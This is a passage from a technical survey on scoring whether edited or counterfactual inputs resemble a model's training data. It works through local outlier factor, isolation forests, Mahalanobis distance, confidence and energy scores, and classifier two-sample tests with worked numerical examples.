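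The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density of training points around the input with the density around its neighbours. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, give the definition in four steps:

1. For each training point p, find dₖ(p), the distance to its k-th nearest other training point.
2. The reachability distance from x to a neighbour p is the larger of d(x, p) and dₖ(p).
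3. The local reachability density of x, or lrd(x), is k divided by the sum of the reachability distances from x to its k nearest training points.
4. LOF(x) is the average lrd of those k neighbours, divided by lrd(x).

With the original five training points and k = 2, the calculation needs the densities of three of them:

| Training point | Two nearest others | d₂ | Reachability distances | lrd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
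| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 2/3 |

The reachability distance from 3 to 4 is 2, although the points are only 1 apart, because d₂ of the point 4 is 2.

The edited input at 7 has neighbours 4 and 3. Its reachability distances are max(3, 2) = 3 and max(4, 1) = 4, so its density is 2/7. Both neighbours have density 2/3, so

LOF(7) = (2/3) ÷ (2/7) = 7/3 ≈ 2.33

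The edited input at 2.5 has neighbours 2 and 3. Both reachability distances are max(0.5, 1) = 1, so its density is 2/2 = 1. The neighbours' densities are 1 and 2/3, which average 5/6, so

LOF(2.5) = (5/6) ÷ 1 ≈ 0.83

A value near 1 means that the input's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. The input at 125 also gets 0.83, because its group has the same pattern at ten times the scale.

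Laugel and colleagues use a simpler ratio. They divide the distance from the edited record to its nearest training example of the same class by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour in the class. They tested it on a two-dimensional version of the iris flower data, with two methods for generating counterfactuals. For one flower, the first method's result scored 0.82 and the second's 12.98. Across all test flowers, 86.7% of the second method's results scored between 0 and 3, and the rest ranged up to about 14.

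At k = 1, LOF equals the ratio used by Laugel and colleagues or 1, whichever is larger. They treat the ratio as equal to LOF here, but it leaves out the reachability distance. LOF would therefore be 1 where they report 0.82, and would match their 12.98.

### What the researcher has to choose

Feature scaling is often the most important choice in measuring distance. For example, an edited loan application has age 40 and income 50,000. One training applicant is 41 and earns 52,000, and another is 90 and earns 50,100. In raw units, the 90-year-old is much closer because income differences are larger numbers than age differences. If we divide each feature by its range, say 72 years and 200,000 in income, the 41-year-old is at a distance of about 0.02 and the 90-year-old at about 0.70. But if a single training applicant earns 20 million, dividing by the range shrinks ordinary income differences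 to almost zero. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation is less sensitive to one extreme value, but is still affected by it.

The distance measure determines how changes to several features add up. Suppose one edit changes a single scaled feature by 0.6 and another changes three features by 0.3 each. The second edit is larger by the sum of absolute differences (L1), at 0.9 versus 0.6, but smaller by Euclidean distance (L2), at 0.52 versus 0.6. The encoding of categories also affects distance. A common encoding gives each category its own 0-or-1 column, so switching categories changes two columns and adds 2 to the L1 distance, twice the most that a numerical feature on a 0-to-1 scale can add.

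Whether an input passes can depend on k, the number of neighbours. The edited input at 7 has an LOF of 3 with k = 1 and 2.33 with k = 2, but only 1.47 with k = 4, which is below the cut-off of 1.5 that popular software uses. If k is small, a strange input can pass because it is close to a single stray training example. A large k makes members of a small group look isolated, because most of their k neighbours have to come from outside the group.

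The last choice is whether to compare the edited input with all the training data or only with the class it should now belong to. If an edit turns a rejected loan application into an approved one, the new record probably still lies close to its original and to other rejected applications, so it will look ordinary when compared with all the training data. Comparing it only with approved applications tests whether it resembles the class the model now puts it in. For a cue-conflict image such as Geirhos's cat with elephant skin, the right class is the question under study, so the researcher would have to compare the image with both cats and elephants.

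Even an edited input close to the right class may get its label for a reason unrelated to the training data. Laugel and colleagues set up a classifier so that it created two small regions with no training examples, each labelled with a class it had learned elsewhere. For 17.8% of the counterfactuals, no chain of small steps, all with the same predicted label, led to a training example of that class. A distance score would miss some of these cases because it doesn't depend on where the classifier's boundaries are.

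### Loss of contrast in high dimensions

Nearest-neighbour distances work less well as the number of features grows. Suppose each input consists of d independent values drawn from a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two inputs is a sum of d terms that average 2 each, so it averages 2d. Random variation in the terms partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √(2/d) times its average, or 45% for 10 values and 2.6% for the 3,072 values of a small colour image. With 3,072 values, the typical distance is 78. Among 50,000 training examples, the nearest would be at about 75 and the farthest at about 82, so the nearest is barely closer than the others.

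The same arithmetic makes edits harder to detect in inputs with many values. Moving ten of the values by four standard deviations each adds 160 to the average squared distance. This raises the typical distance from 4.5 to 13.4 for records with ten values, but only from 78.4 to 79.4 for images with 3,072 values.

This calculation overstates the problem for real data, whose features are correlated. Photographs, for example, vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. But every feature unrelated to the edit still adds noise to the distance, so for images and text, researchers usually measure distance between features computed by a neural network instead of between raw inputs.

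### Four incompatible ways to report LOF

Published LOF values follow different conventions, sometimes under the same name. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) reports plain LOF, where values near 1 are normal and values well above 1 indicate outliers. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses software that returns LOF with a minus sign, and accepts an input if this value is above −1.5. Its results tables report an "affinity score", which is the smaller of 1 and exp(1 − LOF), where LOF is the plain value.

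Dutta and colleagues use the same software library, but they report the average of its labels over many points, where +1 marks a normal point and −1 an outlier. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) does the same. The table applies the four conventions to the two edited inputs from the worked example, with a cut-off of 1.5 for the labels.

| Convention | Input at 2.5 | Input at 7 | Normal values | Example |
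|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LOF | 0.83 | 2.33 | near 1 or below | Wielopolski and colleagues |
| Negated LOF | −0.83 | −2.33 | above −1.5 | Guerrero and Rojas, as a filter |
| Affinity score | 1 | 0.26 | near 1 | Guerrero and Rojas, in results |
| Verdict | +1 | −1 | +1 | Dutta and colleagues; Bilkhoo and colleagues |

A reported "LOF of −0.9" is ordinary if it is a negated LOF, but if it is an average of verdicts (1 for a pass, −1 for a failure), it means that 95% of the points failed. Averaging verdicts also hides by how much points failed, since an LOF of 1.6 and an LOF of 160 both count as −1.

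### Isolation forest and reconstruction error

An isolation forest doesn't measure distances. It picks a feature at random, picks a split value at random between that feature's smallest and largest training values, and repeats this on each side until every training point is alone. Outliers tend to end up alone after few splits. The forest repeats the process for many random trees and averages the number of splits, h, on the path that an input follows. A common version of the score is

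0.5 − 2^(−h/c)

where c is the average number of splits expected for a data set of that size. The score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and Wielopolski and colleagues treat values above 0 as normal.

For the training points 0 to 4, c is 2.57. The edited input at 2.5 takes 2.92 splits on average and scores 0.05, while the input at 7 takes 2.08 and scores −0.07. No split value can be above 4, so inputs at 7 and 7,000 both follow the same path as the training point 4 and get the same score. The score can therefore show that an input is at the edge of the data, but not how far beyond the edge it is. Dividing a feature by a constant leaves the score unchanged, so the forest avoids the scaling problem above.

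An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. A researcher trains one on natural examples, then scores an edited input by its reconstruction error, which is how much the rebuilt version differs from the input. According to Wielopolski and colleagues, the counterfactual method CEM uses this score to check its results.

Suppose the data are people's heights and arm spans, which are nearly equal, and the autoencoder keeps only their average. It reconstructs a person with a height of 180 cm and an arm span of 160 cm as 170 cm for both, a squared error of 200. It reconstructs a person who measures 300 cm both ways perfectly. Reconstruction error detects the broken relationship between features but misses an extreme input that keeps the relationship. A real autoencoder can be nonlinear, so it may do better or worse on the extreme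 input. One with too much capacity may learn to copy any input.

### When the scores disagree

These scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same edited inputs. Wielopolski and colleagues tested their method, PPCEF, which searches for counterfactuals that have a high density within the target class under a normalizing flow. On HELOC, a data set of credit records, with a logistic regression classifier, PPCEF's counterfactuals had an average LOF of 64.7 million. Their isolation forest score was 0.07, which is normal, and their average log-density was the highest of any method compared.

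Duplicate records are a likely cause of such enormous values. If the toy training set contained three copies of the point 4, each copy's two nearest neighbours would be at distance 0 and its density would be infinite. An edited input at 4.01 would have an infinite LOF. Software that adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero returns a huge number instead, and a few such numbers can push the average into the millions. PPCEF's average LOF on the same data was 1.08 with a different type of classifier. Reporting the median or removing duplicates before computing LOF would avoid most of this problem.

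The isolation forest can be too lenient. On a data set of company audits, an older method by Artelt and Hammer produced counterfactuals with an average log-density of −3,586, against 52 for PPCEF. The isolation forest still gave them a score of 0.10, slightly better than PPCEF's 0.08. A few counterfactuals with extremely low density could account for much of the low average, but none of the counterfactuals were plausible by this method's own density criterion.

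Bilkhoo and colleagues report that two scores based on distances to the target class disagreed. For a neural network trained on Californian housing data, they compared the original counterfactual search by Wachter and colleagues with ECCCo, a newer method that also tries to avoid uncertain predictions. The average distance to the nearest 10% of the target class was 0.20 for both methods. LOF with k = 20, scored as 1 for an inlier and −1 for an outlier, averaged 0.47 for Wachter and −0.61 for ECCCo, so about three quarters of the Wachter counterfactuals passed and only a fifth of ECCCo's did. A tenth of the class is hundreds of houses, so the average distance mostly reflects how far a counterfactual is from the general area of the class, whereas LOF with 20 neighbours can detect that its immediate surroundings are empty.

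### Current practice in the CEL benchmark

In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods for generating counterfactuals on 18 data sets, 13 for classification and 5 for predicting a number. They scaled numerical features to between 0 and 1 and used the same data splits and models for every method. This standardisation is useful because earlier papers differed on nearly all the choices described above.

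The benchmark's main plausibility score is the log-density that a normalizing flow assigns to an edited input for the target class, rather than a distance to stored examples. Furman and colleagues fit the flow to records labelled with the classifier's own predictions, so the target class consists of the records the classifier assigns to it. LOF appears only briefly, in its plain form. Using log-density avoids the contrast problem and the choice of k, but it reintroduces the dependence on coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh described for images. It also probably favours PPCEF, which optimises the same kind of density that the benchmark measures.

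No method was best on every measure. Among methods that explain one record at a time, CADEX made the smallest changes and DiCE changed the fewest features, but their counterfactuals had lower densities. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both use generative models, had high densities. Furman and colleagues also report that SACE, which builds counterfactuals from existing cases, adhered most closely to the data manifold, although its counterfactuals were much further from their originals. In an editing experiment, then, the smallest edit that flips a model's answer often does not produce the most ordinary input. A larger edit may give a more natural input, but it brings back the attribution problem of the rewritten film reviews.

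### Closeness to training data and people's ratings

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores like these match what people think of counterfactuals. They trained classifiers to recognise poisonous mushrooms, heart disease and seven levels of obesity, and generated counterfactuals with one method, which steers its results towards typical members of the target class. They chose 85 that covered the range of the automated scores. Online participants saw each one in a table beside its original, with the changed features highlighted.

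In the final sample, 167 people each rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants answered five questions, on whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers agreed closely, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into a combined quality score. They compared this score with seven automated scores, including closeness to the training data, measured as the mean L1 distance to the five nearest training examples of any class.

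Across all 85 counterfactuals, the correlation between closeness and the combined score was between −0.1 and 0.1. The only significant correlation was 0.31, for a "trust score" that divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. In the mushroom data, closeness was one of several scores that had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings. No score had a significant correlation for heart disease, and the notable correlations for obesity involved scores other than closeness. Models that combined several scores usually predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average rating did.

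The direction of the mushroom result is uncertain. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But on their rating scale 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, a negative correlation means people gave better ratings to counterfactuals further from the training data.

The study is also too small to rule out a modest relationship. With 85 counterfactuals, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. Liedeker and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more within each data set. Pooling raw distances from data sets with different features may have hidden some of the relationship. The generation method may also have hidden some of it, because it tends to avoid the strangest records and so leaves less variation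 for a score to explain.

Participants were not asked whether the changed record could belong to a real mushroom or patient. Even "plausible" referred to the explanation. A participant could find it plausible that a fishy smell makes a mushroom poisonous without knowing whether any mushroom has that smell together with the other listed features. The weak correlations are good evidence against using closeness to measure how much people like an explanation, but much weaker evidence about whether closeness identifies records outside the training distribution.

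## Scores from a network's features and confidence

When the tested model is a classifier, its features are already available for measuring distance, as are its class probabilities. Scores built from these need no generative model, and they describe how the classifier itself responds to an edited input.

### Distance to class means

Most of these scores use the features of the penultimate layer, just before the layer that scores the classes. In a ResNet-50, these features form a vector z of 2,048 numbers. Lee and colleagues introduced Mahalanobis scoring for such networks in 2018. It has four steps:

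1. Run the training examples through the network and record the features of each one.
2. Average the features within each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the features around their class means. It records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
4. Compute the edited input's squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

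M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ shrinks distances along directions where the training features vary a lot and stretches them along directions where they hardly vary. Published versions often add a minus sign so that high values indicate ordinary inputs.

Suppose a network has two features, and one class has its mean at (0, 0). Each feature has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. The inverse matrix is then 1/9 times the matrix with rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Edited input A has features (4, 4) and edited input B has (2, −2):

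M(A) = (5 × 16 − 8 × 16 + 5 × 16) / 9 = 32/9 ≈ 3.6

M(B) = (5 × 4 + 8 × 4 + 5 × 4) / 9 = 72/9 = 8

B is a more unusual input than A, even though its Euclidean distance from the class mean is 2.8 and A's is 5.7. This is because B's two features have moved in opposite directions, which rarely happens in this class.

Ren and colleagues proposed a relative variant in 2021. It subtracts the distance under a single bell curve fitted to all the training features regardless of class, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

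M_rel(x) = M(x) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

The idea resembles the background-model ratio for likelihoods, since the subtraction should remove whatever is common to all classes. Suppose the toy network has a second class of the same size and covariance, with its mean at (−6, −6). The overall mean is then (−3, −3), each feature has an overall variance of 14, and the covariance is 13. The subtracted distances are 3.63 for A and 8.67 for B, so the relative scores are −0.07 and −0.67, and A is now the more unusual input. This happens because the two classes differ only along the direction in which both features rise together, while B is unusual in the perpendicular direction, where the subtraction cancels its distance. The cancellation helps if variation in that direction is noise, but an edit may leave traces there.

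### Confidence and the energy score

The network's last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits ℓ_c into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Two scores summarise the result:

maximum softmax probability (MSP) = max_c exp(ℓ_c) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

energy score = log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline in 2016, and Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposed LogitGap, the average difference between the largest logit and the others. For all three scores, a low value suggests that the input is outside the training distribution. The table applies the scores to a classifier with three classes.

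| Logits | What they indicate | MSP | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0 | Strong evidence for one class | 0.999 | 8.00 | 8 |
| 8, 8, 0 | Strong evidence for two classes | 0.500 | 8.69 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Weak evidence for any class | 0.576 | 1.55 | 1 |

Of the three inputs, the one with strong evidence for two classes is the most unusual by MSP and the most typical by the energy score. The scores differ because the softmax function discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged but raises the energy score by 5.

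*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes how this problem affects large datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a classifier may give an ordinary photograph a low MSP when many classes look alike, because the exact class is hard to determine. They proposed using the largest logit instead.

Liang and colleagues recommend keeping only the N largest logits, because the logits of very unlikely classes add noise. They choose N using a small set of ordinary images and artificial outliers, which they make by interpolating between the ordinary images' features and adding noise. They report that LogitGap outperforms earlier scores on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. But a small N would have the same weakness as MSP. With N = 2, the three inputs in the table score 8, 0 and 1, so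 the input that resembles two classes again looks strangest.

### The experiments of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argue that distances between features measure whether the network represents an input unusually, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain, so neither measures whether the input came from the training distribution.

To test the feature distances, they used two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), which process an image as a sequence of patches. All four were trained on ImageNet. The outliers came from ImageNet-OOD (objects from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000), Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). For each combination of network and outlier dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary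 images and outliers. They call this classifier an oracle because no real detector has the advantage of training on both.

Even the oracle, a linear classifier trained on the true outliers, could not clearly separate the harder outliers from ordinary images. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for every feature-based method. This seems slightly too strong, since a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses. Still, Mahalanobis distance will probably do worse than the oracle because it uses only ordinary images.

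In a second experiment, they looked for the directions in feature space that best separate ordinary images from outliers. They ran principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation) on both groups together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. Removing the other directions, most of which had only added noise, raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the transformers.

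Which directions are useful depends on the outliers. With ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. A researcher who chooses directions without seeing any outliers can easily choose the wrong ones. The relative Mahalanobis variant is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only ordinary images, but on the transformers it brought little or no improvement over the plain distance.

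Using the covariance matrix can make outlier detection worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced ResNet-50's covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose throughout, although the bell curves fitted ordinary images less and less well. Giving more weight to directions in which the features vary little helps only if outliers deviate along them, as input B did in the toy example.

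Sometimes a network has not learned the features that a detector needs. A ResNet-18 trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy, but it represented dogs similarly to cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Experiments show that confidence scores can mistake in-distribution images for out-of-distribution ones, and the reverse. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and classifiers were less confident about these than about other ImageNet images. The scores could barely distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD (an AUROC of about 0.6), although they come from the same collection the networks trained on. Conversely, a small network trained to separate automobiles from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. For striped surfaces from Textures, confidence scores did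 no better than chance.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks with a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. On average, MSP let through 66.5% of the outliers. The energy score and the largest logit gave similar results.

The same happens with text. BART, a language model trained on MNLI's premise and hypothesis pairs, classified ordinary test pairs with 96.3% accuracy. At the 95% threshold, the confidence scores failed to flag at least 95% of the pairs from SNLI, which consist of image captions. For QNLI, adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, the miss rate is 83% to 88% in the results table but more than 92% in the accompanying text.

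### What the scores can still detect

A score can measure the wrong quantity and still be useful if that quantity usually changes when an input is outside the training distribution. This claim has some support. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares 17 scores on five networks, each with eight collections of outliers. (Its detector is unrelated to the text-editing method of the same name.) The table gives average AUROCs for five of the scores. MDS++ is Mahalanobis distance after rescaling each feature vector to the same length.

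| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| MDS++ | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

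Performance differs greatly between kinds of outlier, which the averages don't show. With Swin-B, a transformer, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.952 for iNaturalist but 0.791 for SSB-Hard, a collection chosen to resemble ImageNet. Edited inputs usually keep most of the original, so results for outliers similar to the training data are probably more relevant.

Results also depend heavily on the network. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.879 with Swin-B and 0.636 with ResNet-50. Limited data may explain part of this gap, because Yang and colleagues fitted the ImageNet scores on only 12,800 images, 1% of the training set. That may be too few to estimate a ResNet-50 covariance matrix well, since it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. When they used all the training images, the AUROC of k-nearest-neighbour distance with ViT-B/16 rose from 0.448 to 0.778.

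CORE splits the feature vector z into a part that points along the last layer's weights for the predicted class, which determines that class's logit, and a residual at right angles to those weights, which has no effect on that logit. Yang and colleagues found that the residuals of training images from one class tend to point in a common direction. CORE measures how closely a new image's residual matches the common direction of its predicted class, standardises both this similarity and the energy score, and adds them together. The average AUROC was 0.806 for the energy score alone, 0.813 for the residual alone and 0.849 for the sum.

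CORE's lead over MDS++ is only 1.3 points, and CORE's designers made the comparison. But CORE's lowest average in any of the five settings was 0.808, while several competitors did worse than chance on at least one network. For a researcher who can't choose which model to test, avoiding such failures may matter more than the small lead.

Another approach is to change how the network is trained. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, divide the logits during training by the average distance from the input's features to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, this raised MSP's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.967 for clearly different outliers and from 0.880 to 0.929 for similar ones. On ImageNet, it raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.932 for clearly different outliers but only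 from 0.760 to 0.769 for similar ones.

Retraining is a poor option in an editing experiment because it produces a different network from the one under test. The new network may detect odd images better and also rely on different features.

### Edits that leave the features unchanged

A classifier's features mostly reflect what helped it in its task, so an edit can be visible yet barely change them. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a systematic version of this problem. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether OOD scores could detect photographs that contained them. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is close to the average colour of the lesions, than for black ink.

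The photographs with red and black marks might have differed in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the colour charts. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion, keeping each chart's texture. Most of the 40 detection methods they tested across seven benchmarks did significantly worse when the foreign object's colour differed from the colour of the region the classifier relied on. Performance fell more for feature-based methods than for confidence-based ones.

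Their explanation is that a change of colour moves the features along directions in which the training images already vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences along those directions, so the foreign object, like input A in the toy example, gets a low score despite being far from the class mean. Removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features reduced the effect for several methods.

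Object size also matters. Charts covering 10% or more of the image were easy to detect in any colour, so Anthony and colleagues left them out of the comparison. The tested model's features may therefore not look unusual after a small background edit, such as painting over an object.

Edited text can go undetected in the same way. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned RoBERTa as a classifier and used its MSP as the score. This detected texts from unseen classes reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.789 for news topics and 0.888 for Wikipedia subjects. It did worse on film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment (0.637), and was close to chance on HANS, a set of premise and hypothesis pairs generated from templates (0.550).

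In HANS, the hypothesis repeats words of the premise but does not follow from it. Shared words are a fairly good sign in MNLI that the hypothesis does follow, so the classifier is confident and the pair scores as in-distribution. The perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on MNLI detected the HANS templates with an AUROC of 0.983. On the edited film reviews, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.535, lower than MSP. Neither score would be a reliable check on minimal sentiment edits.

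### When a conflict of features looks like an unnatural input

Cue-conflict images, such as those of Geirhos and colleagues, deliberately combine evidence for two classes. A network that uses both shape and texture should produce two high logits for such an image, and therefore a low MSP. The score would flag the image even if the style transfer had left no artifacts.

Removing the flagged images would then bias the result. Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict images. On 70 of them it follows the texture with high confidence. On the other 30 its confidence is low, and it follows the shape in 15 and the texture in 15, so the share of shape answers is 15%. A confidence check that removes those 30 images lowers the share to 0%, because they are exactly the images on which shape had some influence.

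An edit can also produce an unnatural image while barely changing the confidence score. The top class probabilities that Geirhos and colleagues published for their example cat are also its MSP scores: 0.711 for the photograph and 0.639 for the version with elephant skin. The difference is small, and "tabby cat" got almost none of the remaining probability in the edited version, so the uncertainty isn't between cat and elephant. A confidence check would therefore hardly detect the conflict or the unnatural combination in this image. These figures aren't enough to compute the energy score, because probabilities don't show the level of the logits.

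The energy score can avoid the confusion, depending on how the logits respond. If both logits stay at 8 for a conflict image, as in the toy table, the energy score stays high. If each half of the evidence is weaker and the logits are 4, 4 and 0, the energy score falls from 8.00 to 4.70, and the image looks unfamiliar again.

Mahalanobis distance has a similar ambiguity. An image that combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture may have features between the two class means and far from both, but so might an ordinary photograph of a cat beside an elephant. The edited image may instead lie close to the elephant mean. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* points out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from all over the image, so this strengthens the texture class relative to the shape class. CORE's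 residual does not resolve the ambiguity either. It might flag traces of the cat in an image classified as an elephant, but the researcher created that conflict on purpose.

A better reference set can partly separate conflict from strangeness. The ImageNet photographs that Li and colleagues used as evidence against confidence scores are natural images with several correct labels. A researcher can match each cue-conflict image with multi-label photographs of similar MSP and compare their Mahalanobis distances. If the edited images are much further from the class means, uncertainty between classes probably doesn't fully explain the difference. For edited film reviews, reviews with mixed opinions can serve the same purpose.

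Each cue-conflict image also has two source images to compare it with. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the whole set comes from 160 shape and 48 texture sources. Geirhos and colleagues kept only sources that all four of their networks classified correctly, so the sources should be familiar to those networks. Subtracting each source's score from the combined image's score gives two paired differences. If the combined image is far from the cats but as close to the elephants as its texture source is, the network probably represents it as an ordinary elephant.

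### Features of the tested model or of another encoder

An independent encoder, a network trained separately to turn images or texts into features, can represent differences that the tested model ignores. It has no logits for the tested model's classes, so the researcher computes a feature distance as before, but uses the encoder's features for both the tested model's training examples and the edited inputs.

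DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, is a common choice of network. Li and colleagues found that larger models with broader training data improved detection, but slowly. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5% even for the largest DINOv2 model. At the 95% threshold, MSP missed 56% of these outliers with that model and 77% with ResNet-50.

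Anthony and colleagues excluded CLIP from their comparison because its training data probably included their public datasets or similar foreign objects. That precaution is sensible for a benchmark, but an encoder's earlier exposure to photomontages or paintings is less of a problem in an editing experiment, where the reference is still the tested model's training images. If the encoder represents paintings differently from photographs, its features may well distinguish a repainted cat from ImageNet images.

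Using both sets of features helps locate the problem. If the independent encoder places the elephant-skinned cat far from all ImageNet photographs while ResNet-50 places it among the elephants, the image is visibly odd, but ResNet-50's penultimate features don't show it. ResNet-50's answer still may not reflect what it learned about elephants, since the small classifier also placed dogs among the cats. If ResNet-50's features are unusual but the encoder's are not, the picture may be ordinary, with ResNet-50 scoring two labels about equally.

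The choice of layer can change either result. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one kind of foreign object with Mahalanobis distance was the worst for another. A researcher should therefore choose the layer before scoring the edited inputs, preferably by testing several layers on deliberately damaged images. For style transfer, the control suggested earlier, a cat repainted with another cat's fur, can also be used for this test.

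## Testing whether a classifier or a judge can pick out the edited inputs

Each score described so far rests on an assumption about how unnatural inputs differ from natural ones, such as lower density or greater distance. A researcher can avoid such assumptions by mixing edited and natural inputs and testing whether a person or a model can tell them apart.

### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a test that uses an ordinary classifier for this. It has five steps:

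1. Collect equal numbers of natural and edited inputs, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compute how likely that accuracy would be by luck.

If the edited and unedited inputs come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% except by luck. Accuracy on n test inputs then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of √(1/(4n)).

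Suppose a researcher edits a random half of 800 film reviews. A classifier trains on 400 of the reviews and labels 232 of the other 400 correctly, which is 58%. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.025, so the result is 0.08/0.025 = 3.2 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would do that well about once in 1,500 tests.

A test with few held-out inputs can easily miss a small difference between edited and original inputs. By the formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive, a classifier with a true accuracy of 58% gives a significant result (at the 5% level) in 94% of tests with 400 held-out inputs, but in only 48% of tests with 100. Larger differences can be detected with less data. In one of their experiments, a small neural network classified conference papers as being about deep learning or learning theory. With 149 test papers, it detected the difference in all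 500 trials, at a stricter 1% level.

The researcher edited only half of the reviews so that no review appears in both original and edited form. If an original were in the classifier's training set and its edited version in the test set, a classifier that memorised the original would tend to label the edited version "natural". That could push the accuracy below 50% and hide a real difference.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out two drawbacks of the classifier test. Inputs used for training can't also be used for testing, which wastes data when the set is small. The test also loses power because accuracy ignores how confident the classifier was. Using the AUROC of the classifier's outputs instead would recover some of that information.

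### A verdict on the set and not on each input

An accuracy of 58% can come from very different sets of edits. Perhaps 16% of the edited reviews contain an unmistakable flaw and the rest are indistinguishable from natural ones. The classifier would then catch the 16% and label everything else natural, which gives (100% + 16%)/2 = 58%. Every edited review might instead be shifted by 0.4 standard deviations along a single feature, which also gives 58%. The researcher could discard the flawed reviews in the first case, but in the second there are no obvious ones to discard.

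The classifier's outputs for single inputs help distinguish these cases. Each output estimates the probability that the input is edited, so 0.8 means that such inputs are about four times as common among the edited reviews as among the natural ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the inputs the classifier labels most confidently and at the features it uses. When they trained a classifier to separate positive from negative facial expressions, its weights were concentrated on the eyebrows, smile lines and lips.

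An accuracy near 50% is only limited evidence that the edited inputs match the originals, because a better classifier, or the same one with more training data, might have found a difference. A useful check is to damage some inputs deliberately and confirm that the same classifier detects them.

### Choosing the natural inputs for comparison

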